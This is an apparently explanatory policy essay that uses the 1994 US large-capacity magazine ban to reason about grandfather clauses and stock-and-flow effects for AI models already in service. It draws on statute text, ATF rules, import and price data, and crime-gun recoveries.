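# Grandfather clauses and pre-ban stock: what the 1994 US magazine rule implies for AI systems already in service

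## Background: the 1994 ban, grandfather clauses and deployed AI models

A new rule on artificial intelligence (AI) can cover every AI model from the day it starts, or it can exempt the models already in service. An exemption raises the question of how much will stay outside the rule, and for how long. A similar question arose in United States gun law from 13 September 1994 to 13 September 2004, when federal law banned new ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds but left every older one legal. That decade provides evidence on what happens to items that a ban exempts.

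The likeness between a magazine and an AI model may fail at several points. Software doesn't wear out as a magazine does, anyone who holds a file can copy it at almost no cost, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. There is also no established comparison between the two. RAND, a US research institute, looked for lessons for AI governance in nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, but not in guns. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, does compare AI with gun control, but its subject is rights. It argues that the constitutional right to bear arms suits AI better than the right to free speech does, because the right to bear arms is based on the view that dangerous technology should be in many hands. People debating a ban on superintelligent AI have also cited the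 1994 law, as an example of how to define a prohibited thing. The comparison between the two exemptions comes from none of these sources, and is an argument whose worth depends on the details.

### What the 1994 Act banned

A magazine is the container that feeds ammunition into a gun, usually a box with a spring that pushes the next round into place after each shot. Its capacity determines how many times a person can fire before stopping to reload. This matters most in a semiautomatic gun, which loads the next round by itself and fires one for each squeeze of the trigger. Most magazines for such guns are detachable, so the shooter can replace an empty one with a full one. A ten-round limit therefore restricts the number of shots between reloads without limiting the total.

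The U.S. Congress, in the *Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act of 1994*, created two bans side by side. One made it unlawful to manufacture, transfer or possess a "semiautomatic assault weapon", where transfer means passing an item to another person by sale, gift or loan. As the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* explains, the law defined these guns in two ways. It listed some by make and model, among them the Uzi and the Colt AR-15, and it caught others by their features. A rifle that accepted a detachable magazine fell under the ban if it also had at least two of the following:

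- a folding or telescoping stock
- a protruding pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

The other ban defined magazines by capacity instead of listing them. It covered any magazine, belt, drum, feed strip or similar device that could hold more than ten rounds, or that someone could readily convert to do so. These are usually called "large-capacity magazines". The only design exempted was an attached tube that works solely with .22 rimfire, a low-powered type of ammunition. Congress prohibited transfer and possession but, unlike in the weapons ban, did not list manufacture as an offence. This made little difference to the civilian market, because factories could not sell to customers who were not allowed to own the product. The Act still let them supply government agencies, the police, security forces at nuclear sites,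 some retired officers, and licensed manufacturers doing authorised testing.

The magazine ban reached further than the weapons ban, though the weapons ban got most of the press attention. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the US Department of Justice, gives several measures of this. Before the ban, about 40% of the semiautomatic handgun models on the market, and most of the semiautomatic rifle models, came with a large-capacity magazine or had a variant that did. In a 1994 survey, 18% of all civilian guns had magazines of ten or more rounds, which slightly overstates the share with large-capacity magazines because the law allowed ten-round ones. Guns with large-capacity magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime before the ban. Most studies put the share for assault weapons at about 2%, and none of the estimates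 for gun crime as a whole went above 8%.

The weapons ban was also easier to design around. A manufacturer could remove a bayonet mount or a flash hider and sell what was otherwise the same gun. Koper and colleagues describe how Intratec responded when the Act banned its TEC-9 pistol by name. The company removed the threaded barrel and barrel shroud and sold the result as the AB-10, for "after ban". New magazines for the AB-10 could hold only ten rounds, but the pistol also accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. These were still legal because the Act exempted pre-ban magazines, meaning large-capacity magazines dating from 13 September 1994 or earlier. Buyers could therefore still have the prohibited capacity in a new gun.

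Both bans took effect the day the Act became law, almost seven months before ATF, the federal firearms bureau, published its temporary regulations on 6 April 1995. According to the bureau's question-and-answer page, *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons And Large Capacity Ammunition Feeding Devices (SAWs and LCAFDs)*, the bans expired at 12:01 a.m. on 13 September 2004. Federal law then let dealers sell civilians even the magazines marked for police or government use only, though state restrictions stayed in force.

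### Exemption, grace period, sunset and non-retroactivity

A grandfather clause exempts things or activities that already exist when a new rule starts. The phrase comes from the American South, where several states between 1890 and 1908 imposed literacy tests, poll taxes and property requirements on voters, then exempted people whose ancestors had been able to vote before the Civil War. This spared poor white voters and excluded Black ones. The Supreme Court struck these clauses down in 1915, but the name spread to other kinds of exemption. When New Orleans banned pushcart food vendors from the French Quarter in 1972, for example, it exempted those who had worked there continuously for at least eight years. Lawyers now use the term for AI too. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide for companies by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, applies "grandfathering" to systems in use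 before the relevant part of the European Union's AI Act starts to apply.

Three other devices are easy to mistake for a grandfather clause.

A grace period gives existing things more time before they must follow the same rules as new ones. Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Tech Policy Press reports in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

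A sunset clause ends the rule itself. Congress wrote one into the 1994 Act, which is why both bans lapsed after ten years.

Non-retroactivity means a law does not punish what people did before it took effect. A dealer who sold a thirty-round magazine in August 1994 committed no offence under an Act that took effect in September.

Non-retroactivity is probably the most confusing of these, because it doesn't protect existing property, though it sounds as if it should. Keeping a magazine after a ban starts is new conduct, so a law can leave past purchases lawful and still require owners to give up what they bought. Suppose someone bought a thirty-round magazine in 1990 and a ban on possession starts in 1994. If the ban is merely non-retroactive, the purchase stays lawful, but the owner must get rid of the magazine at once. A one-year grace period would delay that until 1995. A grandfather clause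 would let the owner keep the magazine permanently and, depending on its terms, sell it. A sunset clause would not help the owner until the ban lapsed, and it would then help buyers of new magazines just as much.

Lawmakers can combine these devices, as the 1994 Act did with a grandfather clause and a sunset clause. The exemption meant that the ban could take effect only slowly, as old magazines went out of use, and the sunset limited the time it had to do so. In June 2004, Koper and colleagues judged that the law's effects were still unfolding and might not be fully felt for several more years. Congress did not renew the law, and it expired three months later.

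If a ban on AI models includes a grace period, the law states how long existing models can stay in service, assuming that regulators enforce the deadline. Under a grandfather clause with no end date, how long they remain in service depends on how quickly people stop using them.

### Stock and flow

The stock is everything in existence at a given time, and the flow is what is added or lost each year. Suppose a country has 30 million cars, and each year its drivers scrap 2 million and buy 2 million new ones. If the government sets a stricter exhaust standard for new cars only, then from the first day the standard applies to every car added but to almost none of the stock.

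How fast does that change? If drivers scrap one car in fifteen each year, whatever its age, then the share of exempt cars still on the road after *t* years is (1 − 1/15)^*t*. After ten years that is half of them, or 15 million cars. After twenty it is a quarter. This remainder is the long tail: the part of an exempted stock that stays in use for years after a rule starts. (Old cars break down more often than new ones, so the real tail would be thinner at the far end than this sum implies.)

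The effect of a ban with a grandfather clause depends mainly on the size of the stock at the cut-off date and the rate at which it disappears. The stock of magazines was large. Koper and colleagues cite an estimate of 25 million guns with magazines of ten or more rounds in 1994, and many owners have more than one magazine per gun.

The car example also rests on an unstated assumption that nothing joins the exempt group after the cut-off date. Nobody can build a 1993 car in 1995, but the stock inside a country can still grow if importers bring in old items from abroad, as the 1994 Act allowed for pre-ban magazines. The assumption looks weaker still for software. A copy of an old model made next year is identical to the original, so the exempt stock could grow without limit unless the rule treats each copy as a new item.

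Some writing on AI governance already applies this reasoning to hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a requirement that new AI chips carry built-in controls, including attestation, which lets a chip prove to an outsider what it is running. The paper concedes that chips already in data centres, some of which lack attestation, would keep working for a substantial transition period, but argues that governance doesn't need to cover everything as long as it covers new computing power.

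That reply is good when new supply soon far exceeds the old, or when the old items can no longer do what the regulator is worried about. Both could well be true of chips, but neither was obviously true of magazines, since a thirty-round magazine from 1990 holds as many rounds as one from 2000. For AI models, steady improvement in newer models isn't enough to make the reply a good one, because an old model can be far behind the best one and still do what prompted the rule.

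### Models, weights and the products built on them

An AI model is a program trained on text, images or other data. Its developer starts with a very large set of numbers that control the program's calculations, runs the data through those calculations, and adjusts the numbers slightly each time the output is wrong. After enough repetitions, the program can write, translate or recognise faces. The final numbers, called weights, hold nearly everything the model has learned and are stored in ordinary files. A model with seventy billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

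Most people can do little with a model's weights alone. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that a model in isolation lacks the further parts, such as a user interface, that would let someone use it as an AI system. An AI system is the whole product, which combines one or more models with an interface, standing instructions, filters that block certain requests or answers, and tools such as web search. A shop's customer-service chatbot is a system, and the model inside it may also be drafting letters in a law firm's software and summarising notes in a hospital's. A single model can be used in thousands of products. EU law defines a general-purpose model as one that performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of "downstream systems or applications".

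Whoever drafts an exemption therefore has to decide whether it attaches to the model or the system. If it attaches to the model, a company might build a new product on an exempt model years after the cut-off date and argue that the part that matters is outside the rule. This would resemble the AB-10, a new pistol with an old magazine. If the exemption attaches to the system, the rule covers the new product even though its model is old, and each of the thousands of products already on sale keeps its own exemption.

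It also matters who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users access it over the internet without ever possessing the weights, so the provider can change the model or withdraw it for everyone at once. Open Source Defense mentions that open access to Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was removed for twenty days and then restored. No law could have withdrawn and restored 25 million magazines in that way.

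An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published. Anyone can download, keep, copy and alter them. The developer can take the files off its own website, but the copies on other people's machines will still work.

Some deployments fall between these two. A company can install a model on a customer's computers without publishing its weights, and those computers may have no outside network connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists military systems, industrial control environments and sensitive government installations as places that may run "air-gapped" in this way, or connect only now and then. The provider cannot switch off a model there remotely, even though its weights were never public.

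## How pre-ban magazines stayed legal to own, sell and import

The federal magazine ban and its exemptions fit into one subsection of the criminal code, section 922(w) of Title 18, with a definition in section 921 and a marking requirement in section 923. The wording left room for dispute over magazines that were abroad when the ban began, and it was little help to officials trying to tell an old magazine from a new one.

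### Section 922(w), clause by clause

Paragraph (1), as printed in the US Code's *Unlawful acts* (1996), makes it unlawful "to transfer or possess a large capacity ammunition feeding device", the statute's term for a large-capacity magazine. Without an exemption, everyone who owned one on 13 September 1994 would have become an offender that day.

Paragraph (2) prevents this by lifting the ban on possessing or transferring any device "otherwise lawfully possessed on or before the date of the enactment". The exemption applied no matter who had the magazine on that date, so someone who bought their first pre-ban magazine in 1999 was as safe as someone who had owned one since 1985. It covered the magazine through any number of sales, gifts and loans, and had no end date of its own.

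The Act also did not require private sellers to record sales of pre-ban magazines. An earlier draft would have required later sales of exempted guns to be registered, but the drafters dropped that requirement. It applied to guns, so it probably would not have covered magazine sales anyway.

Pre-ban machine guns are easier to identify than pre-ban magazines because they had to be registered. In 1986 Congress banned private possession of new machine guns, with an exemption worded almost the same as the one for magazines. The exemption, now in section 922(o), lets people keep and transfer any machine gun that someone lawfully possessed before the ban. But the National Firearms Act of 1934 already required registration of machine guns with the Treasury, as Krouse (2000) explains in *Gun Control*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, so an official with access to the register can check whether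 a particular gun is an old one. Nobody kept such a list of magazines, so officials had to judge from the magazine itself and whatever paperwork its owner still had.

Paragraph (3) contains the exceptions for official users and testing. Paragraph (4) deals with proof, and it favours the owner. When a person charged under paragraph (1) claims an exemption, the government has to show that the ban applies. The paragraph then makes the lack of a serial number "a presumption" that the ban on possession does not cover the magazine. A person caught with an unmarked thirty-round magazine therefore did not need a receipt from 1993. The prosecutor had to show that someone had made it after 13 September 1994. (By its wording the presumption helps only with possession, so a person accused of an illegal sale might not have been able to rely on it, though the government would still have had the burden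 of proof.)

### Marks on the new magazines, nothing on the old

The presumption makes sense only together with the marking requirement. Section 923(i) required manufacturers and importers to give new large-capacity magazines a serial number showing that they dated from after the ban. ATF's temporary rule of 6 April 1995, *Implementation of Public Law 103-322*, set out the details. Manufacturers had not generally put serial numbers on magazines before 1994, so ATF reasoned that any serial number would show that a magazine was new. It let each company use a single number for everything it made. Such a number shows only that a magazine dates from after the ban, and can't identify an individual magazine or help anyone trace it to a buyer.

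Manufacturers also had to cast, stamp or engrave their name and location on the outside of each new magazine's body, along with the words "RESTRICTED LAW ENFORCEMENT/GOVERNMENT USE ONLY" or, for exports, "FOR EXPORT ONLY". Part of this rule took effect only on 5 July 1995, so a magazine made for the police in the ban's first months could lack some of these marks.

Pre-ban magazines were unmarked. ATF could hardly have asked owners to bring in millions of them for stamping, and marking only new magazines put the work on a much smaller number of companies. But an unmarked magazine could be either pre-ban or made illegally after the ban and left blank. The presumption treated both as pre-ban until a prosecutor showed otherwise. Removing the marks from a police magazine would have had much the same result, provided the removal left no trace. Section 922(k) makes it a crime to possess a firearm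 whose serial number has been removed, but it doesn't mention magazines.

ATF could grant a manufacturer a variance to use marks other than the required ones if the request was reasonable. Several commenters asked it to stop because they feared that companies would use variances to confuse the public about which magazines were legal. ATF's *Implementation of Public Law 103-322* (1998), the final version of the regulations, kept the variances. ATF replied that it had granted them only for police and military purposes, where the applicant had shown a need.

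The paperwork was strictest for the magazines that were easiest to recognise. A police officer buying a new, fully marked magazine had to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it was for official duties and not for resale, and a supervisor had to sign a similar statement. The Act did not require a private owner to sign anything when selling an unmarked thirty-round magazine to a stranger.

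### Why foreign magazines were exempt too

Congress in effect exempted pre-ban magazines twice, once in paragraph (2) and once in the definition. Section 921(a)(31) limited the term "large capacity ammunition feeding device" to devices "manufactured after the date of enactment". A thirty-round magazine from 1990 did not meet that definition, so the ban in paragraph (1) never applied to it and its owner did not need paragraph (2). The definition of assault weapons had no date in it, so the exemption for guns appeared only once.

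The duplication made no difference to a magazine that was already in Ohio in 1994, but an American shop could sell one that was then in a European warehouse only because of the date in the definition.

ATF at first exempted only magazines that someone had lawfully possessed "in the United States" on 13 September 1994, a limit that does not appear in the statute. Under this 1995 rule, importers could bring in large-capacity magazines only for government use, however old the magazines were. The rule drew 129 comments, from gun dealers, doctors, religious groups, members of Congress and campaigners on both sides, and 52 of them objected to this restriction. Opponents made similar arguments in court.

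On 29 July 1996, ATF published *Implementation of Public Law 103-322*, in which it accepted that its earlier interpretation "failed to account for the date" in the definition. It deleted "in the United States" from the regulation and allowed imports of pre-ban magazines for general commercial sale from that day. The final regulations of May 1998 confirmed the change.

A serious argument against the 1996 reading is that it leaves paragraph (2) with no effect, and lawyers normally avoid interpretations that do this to part of a statute. If the ban covers only devices made after enactment, nobody can have possessed one before enactment, so the paragraph exempts nothing. The 1995 reading gave paragraph (2) a purpose, but only by ignoring the date in the definition and adding a geographical limit that Congress had not written.

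Elsewhere in section 922, Congress did limit an exemption to items already in the United States. Section 922(p)(6), part of a ban on guns that metal detectors cannot detect, exempts those "manufactured in, imported into, or possessed in the United States" before a 1988 law was enacted. Section 922(w)(2) has no similar words, which is good evidence that ATF was right to drop the limit. Perhaps the drafters wrote the exemption twice for safety and did not think about imports, though that is a guess.

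An AI statute could have the same gap. If it covered only models trained after a certain date, a model trained abroad before that date could be imported years later and still be exempt. Exempting only models already in service in the country would avoid this.

### Proving the age of an import

ATF did not take an importer's word alone. It required a permit for pre-ban magazines, and the applicant had to show that they dated from 13 September 1994 or earlier. The 1996 rule gave examples of acceptable evidence, any one of which might be enough:

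- marks or physical features that established the magazine's age
- a certification that the importer had held the magazines continuously since before the cut-off date
- a certification that a foreign government had control of them by that date
- a certification that a foreign arms supplier had them by that date

Importers signed the certifications under penalty of perjury and had to support them with documents such as commercial records. ATF estimated that its paperwork would take the average respondent six minutes. In the same rule, ATF admitted that old magazines were in many cases physically identical to new ones, and that investigating their origin abroad was impractical. Officials therefore seldom had anything to check the documents against. If a foreign supplier misdated a shipment, the American importer might sign in good faith and commit no perjury.

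These weaknesses mean ATF would have had trouble noticing if importers brought in newer magazines under old dates, but they don't show that any importer did. The only person who commented on the 1996 rule objected to the permit requirement. ATF kept it, saying that it needed the permit to determine whether a shipment was exempt, and that the extra burden was minimal because another federal law already required a permit.

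### Four magazines in 1999

Suppose four Americans each have a thirty-round magazine at the end of 1999. None works for the police or the government, and their state has no magazine law.

| Magazine | Legal under federal law? | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 1993 and kept | Yes | The government, if it brought charges, had to prove that the magazine dated from after the ban |
| Made in 1990 and sold to a new owner in 1999 | Yes, for both seller and buyer | The government again; neither party had to keep a record |
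| Made abroad in 1992 and imported in 1999 | Yes, if the importer had a permit | The importer had to give ATF evidence of age; once the magazine was in the country, the burden in any prosecution was on the government |
| Made in 1996 | No | The government, which would find this easy if the magazine carried its marks and hard if it was blank |

Only importers had to prove a magazine's age before using or selling it. A customer who bought an imported magazine a week later did not have to prove its age, and neither did someone who had owned one since 1993. Under the 1995 rule, ATF would have refused to let the same magazine in for civilian sale.

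The magazine from 1996 was illegal for its owner under every version of the rules. But if it had no markings and the factory had been producing the same design since the 1980s, the prosecutor would need other evidence of when it was made, such as factory records, a witness, or a small design change that experts could date. Without that evidence, the owner would probably escape conviction, because a court could not tell this magazine from the one bought in 1993.

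### Repairs and replacement parts

It is harder to say how the law treated a pre-ban magazine fitted with new parts. A magazine's spring can weaken, and the metal lips that hold the top round can bend, but Section 922(w) does not mention repair. ATF evidently addressed the subject, because the contents list of its published questions and answers has an entry called "Replacement parts" under assault weapons and large-capacity magazines. Someone copied that list to a gun forum under the title *the rules of the game*. No reliable copy of the answer itself has turned up, so it is uncertain what ATF told owners.

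We can guess from the statute how replacing parts affects a magazine's pre-ban status. The ban depends on when the magazine was made, and putting a new spring in an old magazine looks like repair. Replacing the body looks much more like making a new magazine, especially as ATF required manufacturers to put the marks on the body. But an owner might replace the spring one year, the base plate another, and the body some years after that. None of the original parts would then remain, and no official could tell by looking at the magazine that it dated from before the ban.

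Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, opposed further restrictions on magazines. *Feinstein Seeks to Close Loophole in Gun Law*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported him saying that Congress might as well ban "sheet metal and springs", since a magazine consists of nothing else. That overstates the problem, because most buyers would rather pay for a finished magazine than build one. But such simple construction does suggest that repair could have kept many old magazines in use after their parts wore out. If owners could freely replace worn parts, the stock would shrink mainly through loss, destruction and seizure.

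### Attempts to close the exemption, 1998 to 2001

In March 1998 a shooting at a school in Jonesboro, Arkansas, killed four girls and a teacher. The suspects were boys aged eleven and thirteen, and most of the shots allegedly came from a gun with a fifteen-round magazine. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had written the assault weapons law, and Representative Diana DeGette responded with matching bills. The bills would have ended imports of pre-ban magazines, which had grown quickly after ATF changed its position. They would also have let owners keep the magazines they had but not sell them or give them away, so the exemption would have applied only to the current owner instead of passing with the magazine.

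DeGette said that no one thought the change would have prevented the Jonesboro shooting, but she argued that it might have prevented the death of a Denver police officer in 1997. A group of skinheads had shot the officer fifteen times with a Chinese rifle and an American thirty-round magazine. LaPierre called the bill unenforceable. His objection is reasonable for private sales, since selling an unmarked magazine left no record to check. It is weaker for shops that advertised old magazines openly, and it barely applies to the import ban, because importers already had to apply for permits.

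Feinstein tried again in July. She planned to use a spending bill to ban sales and other transfers. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control advocacy group, supported the plan by publishing advertisements from ten companies still selling old magazines. Its *VPC Releases Gun Industry Ads Exposing Giant Assault Weapon Loophole* (1998) lists Intratec, the maker of the AB-10, among them. The proposal did not become law.

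The next attempt, Feinstein's S. 594, was narrower and would have banned imports but not domestic sales. ProPublica's *S.594* (1999) records that it was introduced on 11 March 1999 with five Democratic cosponsors. The bill did not advance, but in May, after the massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado on 20 April, the Senate adopted Feinstein's import ban as an amendment to a juvenile crime bill. The amendment met "surprisingly little opposition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top GOP Senators Reverse on Checks Into Gun Buyers*.

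On 17 June 1999, the House of Representatives agreed to a similar amendment, which Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, offered and DeGette supported. According to a description in the Congressional Record (1999), it would have banned imports and deleted the date from the definition, while keeping the exemption for magazines lawfully possessed by September 1994. Paragraph (2) would then have had a purpose again, because the definition would have covered old magazines and their owners would have needed the exemption.

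Another amendment that night, from Representative Bill McCollum, proposed to stop juveniles from possessing large-capacity magazines. It needed an extra sentence to cover magazines made before the 1994 Act. By then, people drafting gun legislation evidently assumed that the definition excluded those magazines.

The House and the Senate both approved an end to imports within a few weeks of each other, but neither vote changed the law because they never passed the same bill. The House defeated the bill that contained the Hyde amendment. The Senate inserted its own package, including the import ban, into a different House bill, H.R. 1501, and the two chambers had to settle their differences in a conference committee. The conference stalled, and in June 2000 Krouse said it was an open question whether the conference would resume.

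H.R. 1922, in the 2001–2003 Congress, returned to the broader aim of 1998. According to the summary in LegiList's *HR 1922*, it would have banned imports, removed the date from the definition and ended the exemption for transfers. The summary includes no change to the exemption for possession, so owners could presumably have kept their magazines. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and pre-ban magazines stayed legal to import and sell under federal law until the whole ban expired in September 2004. The rules on import permits and marking remained in the federal regulations for nearly fifteen more years, until ATF (2019) removed them as no longer effective.

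## What happened to the stock of pre-ban magazines

Nobody counted pre-ban magazines when the ban began or ended, so the evidence on what happened to them is indirect and comes from import records, advertised prices and the guns that police recovered.

Much of the evidence comes from work that Congress ordered. The 1994 Act directed the Attorney General to study the effects of the two bans and report within 30 months. The first study covered only 1994 to 1996. For the 2004 evaluation, Koper and colleagues extended the data, in some places to 2003.

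The researchers expected the ban to work in three steps. The magazines would become scarcer and more expensive, scarcity would reduce their use in crime, and then fewer people would be shot. The researchers looked for a change at each step, but did not rigorously analyze the third because they found no clear improvement at the second. This is a sensible way to study a law with a grandfather clause. If they had only compared murder rates before and after 1994 and found no difference, they could not have known whether the ban was useless or had not yet affected the supply.

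### Two estimates of 25 million

The figure of 25 million appears twice in the evaluation, once for guns and once for magazines.

The figure for guns is the 1994 estimate mentioned above, from a national survey by Cook and Ludwig. It includes guns whose magazines held exactly ten rounds and counts each gun once, however many magazines its owner had.

Gun-industry sources cited in the periodical *Gun Tests* in March 1995 estimated that at least 25 million large-capacity magazines were available in the United States, including parts for repairing or extending magazines. Koper and colleagues knew of no precise estimate.

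One figure counts guns and the other counts magazines, so they don't confirm each other. If owners had an average of two large-capacity magazines per gun, 25 million guns would mean 50 million magazines. The industry figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

Many of these magazines were probably fairly new. Among handguns that owners had acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% had magazines of ten or more rounds, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier. Assault weapon makers also produced more than twice their usual number of guns in 1994, as dealers and collectors anticipated the ban. Koper and colleagues think magazine makers probably increased production too, but ATF published no production figures that could confirm it.

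### Imports from 1994 to 2000

Official figures exist for only one part of the flow, which is imports. ATF's records, as Koper and colleagues report them, give the number of large-capacity magazines that importers brought in for commercial sale, and the number it had approved. Rounded to the nearest thousand, they are:

| Year | Magazines that arrived | Magazines that ATF approved |
|---|---|---|
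| 1994 | 67,000 | 78,000 |
| 1995 | 4,000 | 2,066,000 |
| 1996 | 280,000 | 2,795,000 |
| 1997 | 100,000 | 1,890,000 |
| 1998 | 337,000 | 20,815,000 |
| 1999 | 3,664,000 | 13,292,000 |
| 2000 | 346,000 | 6,273,000 |
| All seven years | 4,798,000 | 47,208,000 |

Imports almost stopped in 1995, when ATF allowed them only for government use, and resumed in 1996, when the agency changed its position. (The two million approvals in 1995 are hard to reconcile with the rule in force for most of that year.) About three-quarters of the seven-year total arrived in 1999, the year both chambers of Congress voted to end the trade.

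Only 4.8 million magazines are recorded as additions to the stock, though importers had approval for nearly ten times as many. Koper and colleagues warn that importers may have overstated their holdings to leave room to bring in more. The other 42 million may have arrived after 2000, or many of them may never have existed.

The researchers calculate that these imports could have replaced 19% of the large-capacity magazines that Americans owned at the time of the ban. They divide the imports by 25 million guns, which assumes one magazine per gun. At two per gun, the figure would be a little under 10%.

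### A stock equation

A simple equation gives a rough idea of how much the imports mattered:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + additions

The annual loss rate is the share of magazines that owners break, lose or throw away, or that police seize, each year. The additions to the stock are imports. Magazines made illegally after the ban and passed off as old would also enlarge the apparent stock, but there is no count of them.

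Nobody measured the loss rate, so the 2% a year used here is an assumption. With no additions, a stock of 25 million magazines would fall to about 20.4 million after ten years (25 million × 0.98^10). Adding the 4.8 million recorded imports brings the total back to about 25 million, or 24.7 million if the 2% loss also applies to the imports from the year they arrived. On these assumptions, the country had about as many exempt magazines when the ban ended as when it began.

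Other loss rates give quite different results:

| Assumed yearly loss | Left after ten years, without imports | Left after ten years, with recorded imports | Years for half the original stock to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.6 million | 27.2 million | 69 |
| 2% | 20.4 million | 24.7 million | 34 |
| 5% | 15.0 million | 18.6 million | 14 |
| 10% | 8.7 million | 11.5 million | 7 |

The result also depends on the starting figure. If Americans owned 50 million large-capacity magazines in 1994, a 2% yearly loss would remove about 9 million in ten years, and the recorded imports would replace only around half of them, so the stock would have shrunk slightly. For it to fall a lot before the ban expired, owners would have had to lose or discard something like 5% to 10% of their magazines a year. That seems high for a simple metal or plastic box that people can repair and had good reason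 to keep.

### What happened to prices

If magazines were becoming scarce, their prices should have risen. Koper and colleagues expected higher prices to affect criminals too, even though many of them buy second-hand from private sellers, because second-hand prices tend to follow shop prices. They expected some criminals to be unable to pay and others to give up looking.

To test this, the researchers collected advertisements that eleven distributors placed in *Shotgun News*, a trade publication, between April 1992 and December 1998. They generally used one issue per quarter and gathered 1,277 advertisements for handgun magazines and 674 for rifle magazines.

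A plain average of these prices would be misleading, because the distributors might advertise mostly cheap magazines one year and expensive ones the next. The researchers therefore used a hedonic regression, which separates the effect of an item's characteristics on its price from the effect of the year. They related the logarithm of each inflation-adjusted price to the magazine's capacity, the gun it fitted, the distributor and the year. The estimate for each year measures how prices differed from 1994 prices for otherwise similar magazines. For handgun magazines in 1995 the estimate was 0.44. Because the prices are in logarithms, the 1995 price was *e*^0.44, or about 1.55, times the 1994 price.

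Prices of handgun magazines rose by nearly 50% from 1993 to 1994 and by another 56% in 1995. They then fell unevenly, but in 1998 they were still almost 80% higher than in 1993.

Rifle magazine prices, by contrast, peaked in 1994, fell by more than 20% in 1995, recovered a little in 1996, and were roughly back to their pre-ban level by 1998. Koper and colleagues put the rise from 1993 to 1994 at over 40%, but their regression implies about 73%. The lower figure probably comes from the 1993 price being 42% below the 1994 price.

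Supply may explain much of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of the 788,000 magazines imported from 1994 to 1998 held more than 19 rounds, so most were probably for rifles. American military surplus magazines also fitted some popular civilian rifles. By 1995, Ruger, Sig Sauer and Glock had run out, or nearly run out, of new large-capacity handgun magazines. Demand may have differed too, since people who buy a gun for defence or crime usually want a handgun.

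Even the higher prices were not much of an obstacle. In 1992 and 1993 a TEC-9 pistol cost about $260 in a shop, while its 30- to 36-round magazines averaged $16.50 in the advertisements. Someone who could afford the pistol could afford a magazine at twice that price. Handgun magazines were not hard to find either. In 1998 the selected distributors placed an average of 92 advertisements per issue for the types in the study.

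The researchers did not collect prices for ten-round magazines, so they could not check whether all magazines had become more expensive, though they doubted it. Their data also end just before the import surge. More than two-thirds of the four million magazines imported in 1999 and 2000 held 11 to 19 rounds, as almost all large-capacity handgun magazines do, so handgun magazine prices may well have fallen further.

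### Guns that police recovered in four places

There were no national figures on the use of large-capacity magazines in crime. ATF's records of traced guns did not include magazines, and most police departments did not note their capacity. Koper and colleagues found usable records in four places:

| Place and type of gun | Share with large-capacity magazines before the ban | Share after the ban | Statistically significant change? |
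|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered guns | 13.5% (430 guns, January–November 1993) | 10.3% (626 guns, same months of 2002 and 2003) | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Baltimore, guns from violent crimes | 14.0% (79 guns, same months of 1993) | 13.7% (104 guns, same months of 2002 and 2003) | No |
| Milwaukee County, guns from murder investigations | 20.9% (51 guns, 1991–1993) | 32.4% (83 guns, 1995–1998) | Yes, at the 1% level |
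| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska, handguns tested as evidence | 26.2% (17 guns, 1992–1993) | 22.4% (57 guns, 1995–2002) | No |
| Louisville area, guns sent to a state laboratory | No data | 24% of 681 guns, 1996–2000 | No comparison possible |

The numbers in brackets are counts of guns with large-capacity magazines. A change is significant at the 1% level if chance alone would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time.

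Baltimore provides the largest sample, with 33,403 guns recovered over eleven years. The share of all recovered guns with large-capacity magazines was fairly stable for several years after the ban and then fell, but it hardly changed among guns from murders, shootings, robberies and other assaults. Policing may explain some of the overall fall. Baltimore's police put more effort into catching people who carried guns illegally in the late 1990s, and such people probably favour small handguns that are easy to hide and less likely to take a large magazine. More such seizures would lower the overall share even if violent criminals used the same magazines as before.

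In Milwaukee, by contrast, the share rose strongly, passing 36% in 1997 and 1998, mostly because of handguns. In preliminary records of 48 guns used in murders there in 2000 and 2001, about 11% had large-capacity magazines, compared with 19% of murder weapons before the ban. The true share for 2000 and 2001 could have been as high as 17%, because nearly a quarter of the records did not give the magazine's capacity.

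The Alaskan samples are too small to settle much. The share of handguns with large-capacity magazines fell to 18% just after the ban, rose to 30% in 1999–2000, and fell to 19%, or ten guns, in 2001–2002. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95% confidence interval for the change since 1992–1993 of between a fall of about 22 percentage points and a rise of about 8. The figures from before the ban are also partly guesswork, because the laboratory had not recorded capacity and the researchers inferred it from the model of gun.

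In Louisville the share peaked in 1997 and then levelled off. The level was similar to that in the other places, but there are no figures from before 1996, so we can infer little about the ban's effect.

Taken together, the records show no sign that criminals used fewer large-capacity magazines in the 1990s. Criminal use may have declined after 2000, but Koper and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it had dropped below its pre-ban level. They also caution that they did not choose the four places at random.

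### Virginia's fall and rebound

Later evidence from Virginia is more favourable to the ban. Fallis and Grimaldi (2011), in *Va. data show drop in criminal firepower during assault gun ban*, analysed a state database for the Washington Post. Of the more than 100,000 guns that over 200 local police departments had recovered since 1993, more than 15,000 had large-capacity magazines. The share of recovered guns with these magazines fell to a low of 10% in 2004, the year the ban ended, then rose every year and reached 22% in 2010.

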